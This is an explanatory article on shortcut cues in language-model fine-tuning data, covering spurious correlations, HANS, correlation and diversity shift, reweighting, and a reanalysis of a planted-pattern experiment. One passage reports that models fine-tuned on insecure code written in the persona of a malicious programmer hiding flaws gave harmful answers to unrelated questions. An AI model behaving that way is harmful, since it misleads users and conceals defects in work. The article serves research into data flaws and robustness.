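# Shortcut cues in fine-tuning data: feature ambiguity and distributional narrowness

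## What a shortcut in fine-tuning data is

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the training data but relies on something that doesn't make them right. For example, a developer might train a language model to answer questions about a passage of text, using a set of correct and incorrect answers. By chance, 90% of the correct answers mention a year, such as 1947, and none of the incorrect ones do. Nothing in the data shows that the year is irrelevant, so the model might learn that answers with years in them are better. Asked who wrote a certain novel, it could then give an unnecessary date and name the wrong author. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes this possibility, then tests it with planted dates.

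### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict tokens across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns most of its grammar and general knowledge at this stage. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to make it good at a task or to make it answer in a certain way.

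In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest way to fine-tune, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. Training reinforces an irrelevant year in an answer in the same way as the fact that makes the answer correct.

Other methods train on judgments about answers. A preference pair holds two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The mark applies to the whole answer, with no reason given. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one more than it did before training. Any difference between the two answers, including a year, can help with that. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) instead uses single answers marked good or bad, and makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less so.

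In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers during training. A scoring procedure, such as another model or a simple check of the final number, gives each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to apply any of these methods with fewer computing resources. It freezes the model's original weights, the numbers that training would otherwise adjust, and trains small matrices added alongside them. The rank of those matrices limits how much they can change the model.

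### Cues, shortcuts and tests

The intended feature is the property the developer wants the model to use. In the opening case, it is whether the passage supports the answer. A cue is a property that correlates with correct answers in the training data but does not make them correct. Many papers call it a spurious feature. A shortcut is a rule based on a cue, and it fails when the cue and the intended feature indicate different answers.

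A cue in the data becomes a shortcut only if the model relies on it. In MultiNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word *never* is present. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that one cannot tell from this figure alone whether a model trained on MultiNLI relies on the word. To find out, Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to remove a suspected cue from a sentence pair while keeping the relation between the sentences, then measured whether the trained model's prediction changed. BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words, relied on nine of ten suspected cues. RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same pairs, relied on six.

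*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its general name, shortcut learning, and grouped under it failures that researchers had treated separately. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan. The paper's simplest demonstration is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

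Developers usually check a model on a held-out test: they set aside a random part of the data before training and score the model on it afterwards. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it misses a shortcut because a random split puts the same coincidence into both parts. Sorting by shape, sorting by position and counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) all work on the held-out stars and moons, so a high score doesn't show which of the three rules the model learned.

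Even an imperfect cue can produce a high score. On held-out pairs built like those in the opening case, a rule could pick whichever answer contains a year and guess when neither does. It would be right on the 90 of every 100 pairs where only the correct answer has a year, and on about half of the other ten, so it would score 95% without using the passage. A larger held-out test would only measure that 95% more precisely. The overall score gives a developer no reason to suspect the years, but one who already did could score the ten yearless pairs separately and see accuracy drop to 50%.

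Examples on which the rules conflict can separate them. A counterexample is a training example in which the cue and the intended feature point to different answers, such as a correct answer without a year beside an incorrect one with a year. With enough counterexamples in the data, training no longer rewards following the cue. A reversed-cue test puts the conflict in the test data instead, with the cue pointing to the wrong answer every time. A model that follows the intended feature should do about as well as before, while a model that follows the cue should score close to zero, which is far below chance and so hard to mistake for guessing. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same idea for images. When a picture has the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, standard networks answer "elephant".

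### Judging a sentence pair from half of it

Much of the early evidence of shortcuts in language data comes from natural language inference, a task in which the model gets two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers at Stanford showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one new sentence for each label. The later MultiNLI dataset used the same procedure with more kinds of text.

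Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both. To check for cues in the data, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone, using only single words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. Researchers call such a test a partial-input baseline. If a model does well without the part of the input that the task depends on, the data contains cues.

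The cues came from the habits of the crowd workers. A worker could quickly contradict a caption by adding *not* or *nobody*, or by saying that everyone was asleep. A worker could write a sentence that surely followed from the caption by replacing *dog* with *animal* and the scenery with *outdoors*. The instructions probably contributed to these habits, because their sample answers used *animals* and *outdoors* the same way.

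At about the same time, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar test on ten datasets. A model given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and on one it outscored the best published system given both sentences.

A partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model with the full input uses it. Gururangan and colleagues provided partial evidence of such use by splitting the SNLI test set into examples that their partial-input classifier had labelled correctly and examples that it had missed. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The model therefore relied on the cues, or at least did much better where they were present, but scoring 72.7% on a three-way choice means that it had also learned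 much more than the cues.

These cues became stronger when language models replaced the crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers received. BERT, fine-tuned on the second sentences alone, correctly labelled between 86% and 96% of the model-written examples, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which appeared more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated.

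### HANS and the shared-words rule

Some cues lie in the relation between the two sentences, so a partial-input baseline cannot find them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied one such cue, shared words, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. When every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, the right label in MultiNLI is usually "entailment". Among the 392,702 training examples, they counted 2,158 that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can label these correctly by learning a separate cue about negation, without abandoning the shared-words rule.

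Their test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), breaks the link between shared words and the label. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, a thousand from each of thirty templates, and in every pair the second sentence reuses words from the first. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs. The other half, where it does not follow, is a reversed-cue test. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The pairs cover three forms of the rule: lexical overlap, which is any reuse of the words; subsequence, where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first; and constituent, where it is a complete grammatical unit of the first, such as a clause.

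BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, it was nearly perfect where relying on shared words gives the right answer, but it scored at most 16% on each of the three forms where doing so gives the wrong answer. Difficulty does not explain the gap, because crowd workers did equally well on both halves of HANS, although they found it harder than MultiNLI and averaged 76%. Three linguists reached 97% on HANS.

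BERT was capable of making the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built on the HANS templates to the training data, none of them in the test, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part. It might have memorised the templates. On a different set of sentences, about comparisons, the same addition raised accuracy on short misleading pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%, so some of what BERT learned carried over and much of it did not. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) instead used training data that reinforced the shortcut. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a much larger model than BERT, on examples in which full word overlap always meant entailment, and its accuracy on misleading overlap pairs fell towards zero.

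### How later language models do

Large language models can attempt HANS from instructions alone, without being fine-tuned for it on sentence pairs. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o prompted this way scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS, while the paper's own fine-tuned BERT scored 84% and 52%. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) broke HANS scores down by form and found large differences between models.

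| Model | Lexical overlap: helps / misleads | Subsequence: helps / misleads | Constituent: helps / misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned (McCoy and colleagues) | 95% / 16% | 99% / 4% | 98% / 16% |
| Llama-2-13B, prompted (Yuan and colleagues) | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted (Yuan and colleagues) | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |

Llama-2-13B behaves much like BERT on two of the three forms, while GPT-4 leans only mildly towards the cue. Asking Llama-2-13B for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on the misleading subsequence pairs from 6.0% to 56.8%, but lowered it on the helpful pairs from 99.7% to 52.5%. With both accuracies near 50%, the model was mostly guessing instead of using the shortcut.

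These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well do better. More importantly, they answered from a prompt, so their scores don't show what a large model learns when a developer fine-tunes it on data full of cues. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) provides some evidence from models of up to 32 billion parameters fine-tuned on 32 SNLI examples. One model scored 82.9% on SNLI and 57.1% on HANS; guessing gives 50% on both. Several others had barely learned SNLI, so their poor HANS scores may reflect too little training rather than a shortcut.

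*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives a clearer recent case, from reinforcement learning, in which only one of two equally strong coincidences in the training data became a sizeable shortcut. A model learned to answer questions with a search tool and a programming tool, and the experimenters added a made-up web-index tag to the factual training questions, for which search is useful. When the tag later appeared in mathematics problems, the measure of needless searches rose by 39.2 on one test set and 19.9 on another. Adding a code-like tag to the mathematics training questions, with the same imbalance in the data, had almost no effect on factual questions in one test set and a small effect in another.

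Two faults in fine-tuning data can let a model learn unintended rules. Shuieh and colleagues call them feature ambiguity and distributional narrowness. In feature ambiguity, a cue and the intended feature occur together in training, so both explain the correct answers. In distributional narrowness, the training examples cover only a small part of the task, so they don't determine how the model should behave on the rest.

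## Feature ambiguity and distributional narrowness defined

Shuieh and colleagues introduced the two terms to describe fine-tuning data they had deliberately spoiled. To create feature ambiguity, they planted an extra word or pattern, such as the needless years, in only the correct answers. In another case, only the correct solutions to arithmetic problems contained a common word such as *number* or *in*.

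Distributionally narrow datasets restrict the prompts or the answers to a small part of the task. In one version, every correct answer to an arithmetic problem lies between 1 and 5. For instance, the answer to a problem about baseball cards was originally 20, and the altered prompt adds an instruction to divide the result by 20, so the correct answer becomes 1. The solution contains no error, but a model trained on such problems could learn to give small numbers and then fail on ordinary problems. In another version, the chosen answer to every question about a passage is "no answer".

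These definitions describe how to build a dataset with either fault, but not how to measure the extent of the fault in a given dataset. An older, more exact pair of terms from image classification provides a way to measure both.

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

*DecAug* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways in which test pictures can differ from training pictures. Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, illustrates correlation shift because 5s are usually green and 4s usually red in training, but the colours are swapped in the test. PACS, which contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, illustrates diversity shift because researchers usually train on three of the styles and test on the fourth. NICO, a collection of animals and vehicles in various settings, has both problems because some settings are new in the test and some are associated with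 particular animals, such as someone's hand with birds.

A largely overlapping team turned the two ideas into formulas. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, start from a fixed rule that gives each input its label. The rule depends on some features of the input and ignores the rest: a picture of an airplane gets the label "airplane" whatever the plane's colour. The features that matter must occur in both the training data and the test data, with the same relation to the label in each. The formulas apply to the features that don't matter:

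$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\int_{S}\left|p(z)-q(z)\right|dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\left|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\right|dz$$

- $D_{\text{div}}$ is the diversity shift and $D_{\text{cor}}$ the correlation shift.
- $p$ stands for probabilities in the training data and $q$ for probabilities in the test data.
- $z$ is a value of a feature that doesn't matter, such as the colour green, and $p(z)$ is how common it is in training.
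- $S$ is the set of values that occur in only one of the two datasets, and $T$ is the set of values that occur in both.
- $y$ is a label, and $p(y\mid z)$ is the probability of that label among training examples with the value $z$.
- The integral sign means adding up over all values. For a feature with only a few possible values, it is an ordinary sum.

Diversity shift therefore adds up the probability of values found in only one of the two datasets. Correlation shift measures how much the labels that go with values found in both datasets have changed. The square root gives little weight to values rare in both datasets. The factor of one half keeps each measure between 0 and 1, since two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total. Ye and colleagues also assume that each label is equally common in training and test.

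Take a cue with two values, each present in half of the examples in both training and test. There are two labels, and the cue predicts the right one 90% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in the test. For either value of the cue, the probability of the label it points to falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the probability of the other label rises from 0.1 to 0.5. These changes total 0.8. The weight is $\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}=0.5$, so

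$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.8)=0.4.$$

Both values of the cue occur in both datasets, so $S$ is empty and the diversity shift is 0. If the cue were right only 10% of the time in the test set, the correlation shift would be 0.8.

Now suppose that every training prompt has format A, while half of the test prompts have format A and half have format B. Only B belongs to $S$, so

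$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,|0-0.5|=0.25.$$

The correlation shift is 0 if prompts in format A have the same mix of labels in both datasets. Oddly, the diversity shift is 0.495 when 99% of test prompts are in format B but jumps to 1 when all of them are, because format A then also occurs in only one of the datasets. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas are possible.

Real data doesn't come with a list of its features, so Ye and colleagues train a neural network to tell training examples from test examples, then apply the formulas to the features it has learned to use. They checked the method on versions of Colored MNIST altered by known amounts. When they changed the strength of the link between colour and label from 0.1 in training to 0.5 in the test, the estimates were 0.34 for correlation shift (the exact formula gives 0.4) and 0.00 for diversity shift. When they instead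 coloured the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, the estimates were 0.00 for correlation shift and 0.93 for diversity shift.

Feature ambiguity and distributional narrowness are faults in the training data, whereas the two shifts compare the training data with a particular test set. In the example of the needless years, the 100 pairs contain 200 answers. All 90 answers with a year are correct, but only 10 of the 110 without one are. The correlation shift is 0.45 if years are just as common in the test set but unrelated to correctness. It is 0 if the test set is a held-out part of the same data, even though the training data has the same fault in both cases.

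The image researchers' terms are still in use. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates diversity shift to covariate shift, an older statistical term for a change in how common different inputs are while the correct label for each stays the same. It traces correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both the label and the cue.

### Rules that fit the training data equally well

A model with two weights is enough to show what each fault leaves open. Let the intended feature $c$ be either 1 or −1, and let the correct output be $c$ itself. The model also receives a cue $s$, and it computes

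$$\hat{y}=w_c\,c+w_s\,s.$$

If $s=c$ in every training example, the output is $(w_c+w_s)\,c$. This is correct whenever the two weights sum to 1, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data without any error. They separate only on a counterexample:

| Weights $(w_c, w_s)$ | Output in training, $c=1$, $s=1$ | Output on a counterexample, $c=1$, $s=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the intended rule | 1 | 1 |
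| (0, 1), the shortcut | 1 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 5 |

More examples of the same kind would not narrow the choice. In this small model, a single counterexample would determine the weights, because it adds the requirement $w_c-w_s=1$, and only (1, 0) meets both requirements.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned 100 BERT models on MultiNLI, varying only the random choices made during training. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MultiNLI's own test, but their scores differed widely on tests designed to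 expose shortcuts.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which using the cue improves the held-out score. Suppose a model can detect the intended feature well enough to be right 80% of the time, while the cue is right 90% of the time. The cue then fits the training data better. In the two-weight model, both features fit the data equally well, so the outcome depends on the model and the training procedure.

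Distributional narrowness leaves a similar set of rules open, but they disagree about something that never varied. Suppose that a model judges statements. Let $c$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $b$ be a background setting: 1 if the prompt asks the model to accept true statements, and −1 if it asks the model to accept false ones. The correct output is $c\times b$. If all the training prompts ask for true statements, $b$ is always 1, and $c\times b$ is the same number as $c$. In the model

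$$\hat{y}=w_1\,c+w_2\,c\,b,$$

every pair of weights that sums to 1 again fits perfectly. With the weights (1, 0), the model ignores the instruction and gets every prompt of the other kind wrong.

Narrowness is thus also a form of ambiguity. Any term multiplied by $(b-1)$ is zero throughout training, so a rule can include any number of such terms and still fit the data. It is also impossible to tell from the training examples whether $b$ should matter. If $b$ stood for the typeface of the prompt, the right rule would ignore it, but the training examples would look the same.

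The two faults also differ in how easily a developer can notice them. A cue varies with the correct answers, so a search for words that predict the label can find it. A background setting that never changes doesn't predict anything within the data, so the developer has to think of it or compare the data with examples from elsewhere.

D'Amour and colleagues' example from epidemiology has the same structure. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people initially grows at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and $D$ is how long that person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. Growth of 0.1 a day could mean $\beta=0.3$ with five infectious days, or $\beta=0.2$ with ten. The model predicts that about 58% of the population will eventually be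 infected in the first case and about 80% in the second. Early data can't distinguish the two cases because the full growth rate is $\beta b-1/D$, where $b$ is the share of people who can still catch the disease, and $b$ is always close to 1 in those data.

Unlike these small models, which are trained from scratch, a pretrained language model has already learned from many kinds of prompt, so it may correctly handle a setting that is missing from the fine-tuning data.

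### Reweighting and missing regions

One common remedy works by making some training examples count more than others. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, write the weight of an example as

$$W=\frac{p_{\text{wanted}}}{p_{\text{train}}},$$

where the top is how common its combination of features should be, and the bottom is how common it is in the training data. Take 1,000 examples in which the cue points to the right label 900 times and to the wrong one 100 times. To make the two groups equally important, the developer gives each of the 900 a weight of $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56, and each of the 100 a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. A model that follows the cue is then right on only half of the weighted data.

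Reweighting depends on having counterexamples, preferably varied ones. With only ten in 1,000, each would need a weight of 50, and a large model could memorise them. In MultiNLI, weighting the counterexamples to the shared-words rule about eight times as heavily as the examples that support it would balance the two groups, but a model could still get about half of those counterexamples right by using the negation cue.

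If there are no counterexamples, the formula divides by zero. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) illustrates a perfect cue with training pictures in which every square is red, every ellipse is yellow and every heart is blue. No choice of weights can add a red ellipse to this data. Format B in the earlier example has the same problem, because its weight would be $0.5/0$.

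A perfect cue therefore also creates a missing region, which consists of the cases where the cue and the intended feature conflict. A developer who has identified the cue knows to add these cases, such as red ellipses or correct answers without years. But with narrow data, the missing region may include other prompt formats, longer answers, harder questions and much else, and examples of one of these may not help with the others.

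*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides test inputs by whether they fall within the support of the training data, meaning the set of inputs that have any chance of occurring in it. Ordinary reweighting works if the training support covers the test support. The paper's method also handles cases where it doesn't. It uses reweighted training examples for test inputs inside the training support, but it needs validation examples for those outside, so the developer must still obtain data from the missing region.

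How much a model can infer about a value absent from training also depends on whether the feature varied in the training data. Wiles and colleagues use the term "unseen data shift" when the test contains values absent from training, but only if the training data contains at least two other values. A model trained to recognise shapes from both red and blue examples could learn that colour is irrelevant, so it may also recognise green shapes. Fine-tuning on a single prompt format provides no such evidence that format is irrelevant. Diversity shift doesn't capture this difference. If the training prompts were split evenly between formats A and C, and the test prompts were half B, a quarter A and a quarter C, the score would again be 0.25.

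An intermediate case, which Wiles and colleagues call low-data drift, occurs when a value is present in training but much rarer than in the test. If one training prompt in 1,000 had format B, reweighting would be possible in principle, but the model's behaviour on half of the test would depend on very few examples.

### Cases that fit both descriptions

Shuieh and colleagues sorted nine planted patterns into six cases of feature ambiguity and three of distributional narrowness, but several could go either way. They count the arithmetic answers between 1 and 5 as narrowness, but whether "small number" is also a cue depends on the rejected answers. If these contain large numbers, size separates good answers from bad, as the years did. If they contain wrong numbers between 1 and 5, size doesn't separate them, and the data is merely narrow. In the baseball-card problem, the rejected answer stops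 after proposing to divide 20 by 20 and never gives the result. The chosen answer therefore differs from it in ending with a small number as well as in finishing the calculation.

SFT has no rejected answers to compare with the ones the model is trained on. Every training answer ends in a small number, so training makes small numbers more probable, whether we call the flaw in the data a cue or a gap.

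Other patterns are just as hard to classify. In one, the correct answer always comes from the last 70% of the passage. Shuieh and colleagues class this as ambiguity, but it could equally be narrowness, because no training question concerns the first 30%. In another, correct responses use only the words *answer*, *of* and *was*. They class this as narrowness, but *answer* and *was* also serve as cues in one of their ambiguity conditions.

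The formulas don't settle these cases either, because they assume that each label is equally common in training and test, and restricting the answers to small numbers breaks that assumption. Training lacks a range of labels, not a value of some irrelevant feature. Ye and colleagues suggest reweighting to even out unequal labels, but reweighting is impossible for labels that never occur.

The boundary between feature ambiguity and distributional narrowness can also depend on which data are compared. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset of insecure computer code in which every example shares the persona of a malicious programmer hiding the flaws. The persona never varies within the dataset, which looks like narrowness. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues nevertheless call the link between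 the persona and the coding task a spurious correlation, because the two seldom occur together in the much broader pretraining text. They identify the hidden variable as the intention of whoever compiled the dataset, which determined both the task and the persona.

Their evidence that the persona matters comes from a comparison by other researchers. Models trained on the malicious version gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while models trained on the same insecure code presented as teaching material did not. The persona is constant within each dataset, so no one could separate its effect from the task's using one dataset alone. Comparing the two reveals its effect because the persona differs while the code stays the same.

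### Training algorithms and the two shifts

Many datasets fit both descriptions, so the distinction is useful mainly if the two faults need different fixes. Ye and colleagues tested this by comparing 15 algorithms designed for unfamiliar test data with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training examples. They used four image datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. An algorithm gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy was above the margin of error around ordinary training's result, and lost a point for each where it was below.

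No algorithm beat ordinary training on both kinds of shift. RSC, MMD and SagNet beat it on diversity shift but did worse on correlation shift, and VREx and GroupDRO did the reverse. The remaining ten beat it on neither.

The gains were often small. On PACS, RSC scored 82.8%, compared with 81.5% for ordinary training. The two winners on correlation shift, VREx and GroupDRO, led only because of Colored MNIST, where they scored 56.3% and 32.5% and ordinary training scored 29.9%. Colored MNIST has only two classes, so 29.9% is well below chance and indicates that the ordinarily trained model followed colour. On the two more realistic datasets, neither algorithm differed clearly from ordinary training. The results support testing a remedy on both faults, but they are weak evidence that any of these algorithms reliably fixes either one.

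*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that fine-tuning several models separately and averaging their weights works against diversity shift but not against correlation shift, and it gives a possible reason for the difference. On unfamiliar inputs, the separate models make partly different errors, which averaging can reduce. If all the models have learned the same cue, they make the same errors, and the averaged model relies on the cue too.

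Wiles and colleagues were more optimistic about general-purpose remedies. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods and found that pretraining and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training pictures) often produced large gains, although the best method varied with the dataset and the kind of shift.

The two shifts can also affect each other. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), whose experiments include diagnosing skin cancer from images, found that diversity shift can make models rely less on a cue. This is surprising, because a model that can't find the features it needs might be expected to fall back on the cue. A test that changes both the cue and the general look of the examples could therefore make a shortcut appear weaker than it is on familiar-looking inputs.

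All of these comparisons used image classifiers, so their rankings of the algorithms may not hold for fine-tuning on text. A language model writes its answers instead of choosing from a short list of labels, and its pretraining data is much broader than a typical image collection.

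## The experiment that compared the two faults

Shuieh and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, planted both faults in fine-tuning data and published the results in May 2025. They started with Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They built nine datasets, each with its own planted pattern, and made two versions of each, one with the pattern in 10% of the examples and the other with it in 90%. They then trained every model on every version with SFT, KTO and DPO, producing 162 trained models.

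### The nine planted patterns

Two of the datasets contain arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school mathematics. One has the planted common words, such as *number*, and in the other, all the answers are between 1 and 5.

Four datasets contain questions about a passage. The questions come from *QuAC*, a collection for which Choi, He and colleagues (2018) paired up crowd workers. One worker asked questions about a section of a Wikipedia article without seeing it, and the other answered with an excerpt from the section, or with "no answer" if the section didn't contain an answer. Shuieh and colleagues planted particular words in the correct answers in one dataset and dates in the correct answers in another. In the third, they made the answers come from the last 70% of the passage, and in the fourth, the chosen answer is always "no answer".

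The last three datasets ask for a short text that obeys formal constraints. One prompt limits sentences to 12 words and requires every sentence to end with the word *upon*. The chosen answer obeys both constraints, while the rejected one keeps to the limit but ends a sentence with *morning*. A second dataset combines the same kind of ending rule with what appears to be a ban on certain words. In the third, correct responses use only the words *answer*, *of* and *was*.

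The table gives the average accuracy of the three models, first with the pattern in 10% of the training data and then with it in 90%.

| Planted pattern | Fault, according to Shuieh and colleagues | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: common word in correct solutions | Ambiguity | 55.1% / 56.7% | 80.2% / 80.7% | 77.5% / 78.1% |
| Arithmetic: answers from 1 to 5 | Narrowness | 53.8% / 64.3% | 80.0% / 75.1% | 78.7% / 77.9% |
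| Passages: particular words in correct answers | Ambiguity | 46.6% / 46.9% | 31.1% / 30.6% | 30.5% / 30.7% |
| Passages: dates in correct answers | Ambiguity | 39.9% / 42.3% | 30.4% / 31.7% | 31.1% / 30.2% |
| Passages: answers late in the passage | Ambiguity | 43.9% / 32.0% | 30.2% / 29.0% | 30.5% / 30.1% |
| Passages: "no answer" | Narrowness | 46.5% / 10.8% | 30.7% / 20.0% | 30.9% / 28.4% |
| Constraints: word limit and ending rule | Ambiguity | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 3.9% / 4.2% |
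| Constraints: banned word and ending rule | Ambiguity | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.6% | 11.9% / 13.3% |
| Constraints: only three words used | Narrowness | 38.5% / 32.9% | 38.4% / 39.9% | 40.1% / 37.1% |

Planted words and dates barely changed accuracy. Training mostly on "no answer" lowered SFT's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, and KTO's and DPO's by less. Restricting the arithmetic answers to small numbers raised SFT's accuracy by 10.5 points but lowered KTO's by 4.9.

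Some of these averages combine very different results. With "no answer" in 90% of the data, KTO lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score only from 34.1% to 31.2%, but the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 29.7% to 6.9%, below the 13.3% it scored with SFT. So KTO did not reliably protect against this fault. DPO's 11.9% on the banned-word dataset comes almost entirely from the smallest model, which scored 34.0% while the other two scored 0.3% and 1.3%.

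The two datasets with an ending rule provide almost no evidence about the planted patterns, because a model that already scores zero cannot get worse. The zeros are also odd, because Meta's report on the two larger models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists a score of 87.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Ending every sentence with a word like *upon* may be much harder than following the usual instructions, or the scoring may have been too strict.

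### How much of the change could be chance

Shuieh and colleagues trained one model for each combination, so their results don't show how much accuracy would vary between training runs with different random seeds. The choice of test questions adds further uncertainty. Every individual model's arithmetic score is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests the test had 500 problems. On a test that size, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 4 points in either direction. The 1.6-point rise with planted words is well within that margin, but SFT's 10.5-point rise with small answers is well outside it. All three models improved with small answers, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain that rise.

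The passage datasets suggest that SFT scores can vary for other reasons too. When only 10% of the data contains the pattern, the four datasets should be much alike. KTO and DPO did score between 30.2% and 31.1% on all four, but SFT scored between 39.9% and 46.6%. That 6.7-point spread is larger than the effect of raising the share of planted words or dates to 90%. It could come from random variation between runs, differences in the questions, or an effect of the patterns that is already present at 10%. Testing a version with no planted pattern would help separate these explanations, but the lowest share Shuieh and colleagues tested was 10%.

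### The gap between training methods

Shuieh and colleagues concluded that the preference-based methods, DPO and KTO, can be relatively robust to planted patterns in mathematics, while SFT does better on complex tasks that depend on a long context. They recommend matching the training method to the task and the kind of flaw in the data. Scores differ greatly between methods, but most of the difference is present when only 10% of the data contains the pattern. On arithmetic with planted words, KTO leads SFT by 25.1 points at 10% and by 24.0 points at 90%. If the pattern caused this gap, one would expect the gap to grow as more of the data contained the pattern.

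Meta's published scores for the untuned models suggest a different explanation. The table compares them with the models' scores after training on the arithmetic data with 10% planted words. The untuned score for the smallest model comes from NVIDIA's *Model Information*, which reproduces Meta's results.

| Model | Before this training | After SFT | After KTO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 77.7% | 46.8% | 69.6% | 67.4% |
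| 8 billion parameters | 84.5% | 53.0% | 81.2% | 79.2% |
| 70 billion parameters | 95.1% | 65.6% | 89.8% | 86.0% |

KTO and DPO left the models 3 to 10 points below their published scores, and SFT left all three about 30 points below. Meta's test included eight worked examples in the prompt, which may account for some of the difference but can't explain why SFT did so much worse than KTO and DPO. The simplest explanation is that the models could already solve these problems, KTO and DPO changed them little, and SFT damaged them regardless of the share of planted words.

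SFT can lower accuracy without any planted cue. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's original solutions, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead trained it on its own correct solutions, accuracy rose to 94.6%. They argue that a model's own solutions disturb its way of reasoning less than someone else's do. The 9-point loss is much smaller than the 30-point loss, though the models and training settings were different. It still shows that lower accuracy after SFT is not by itself a sign of a shortcut.

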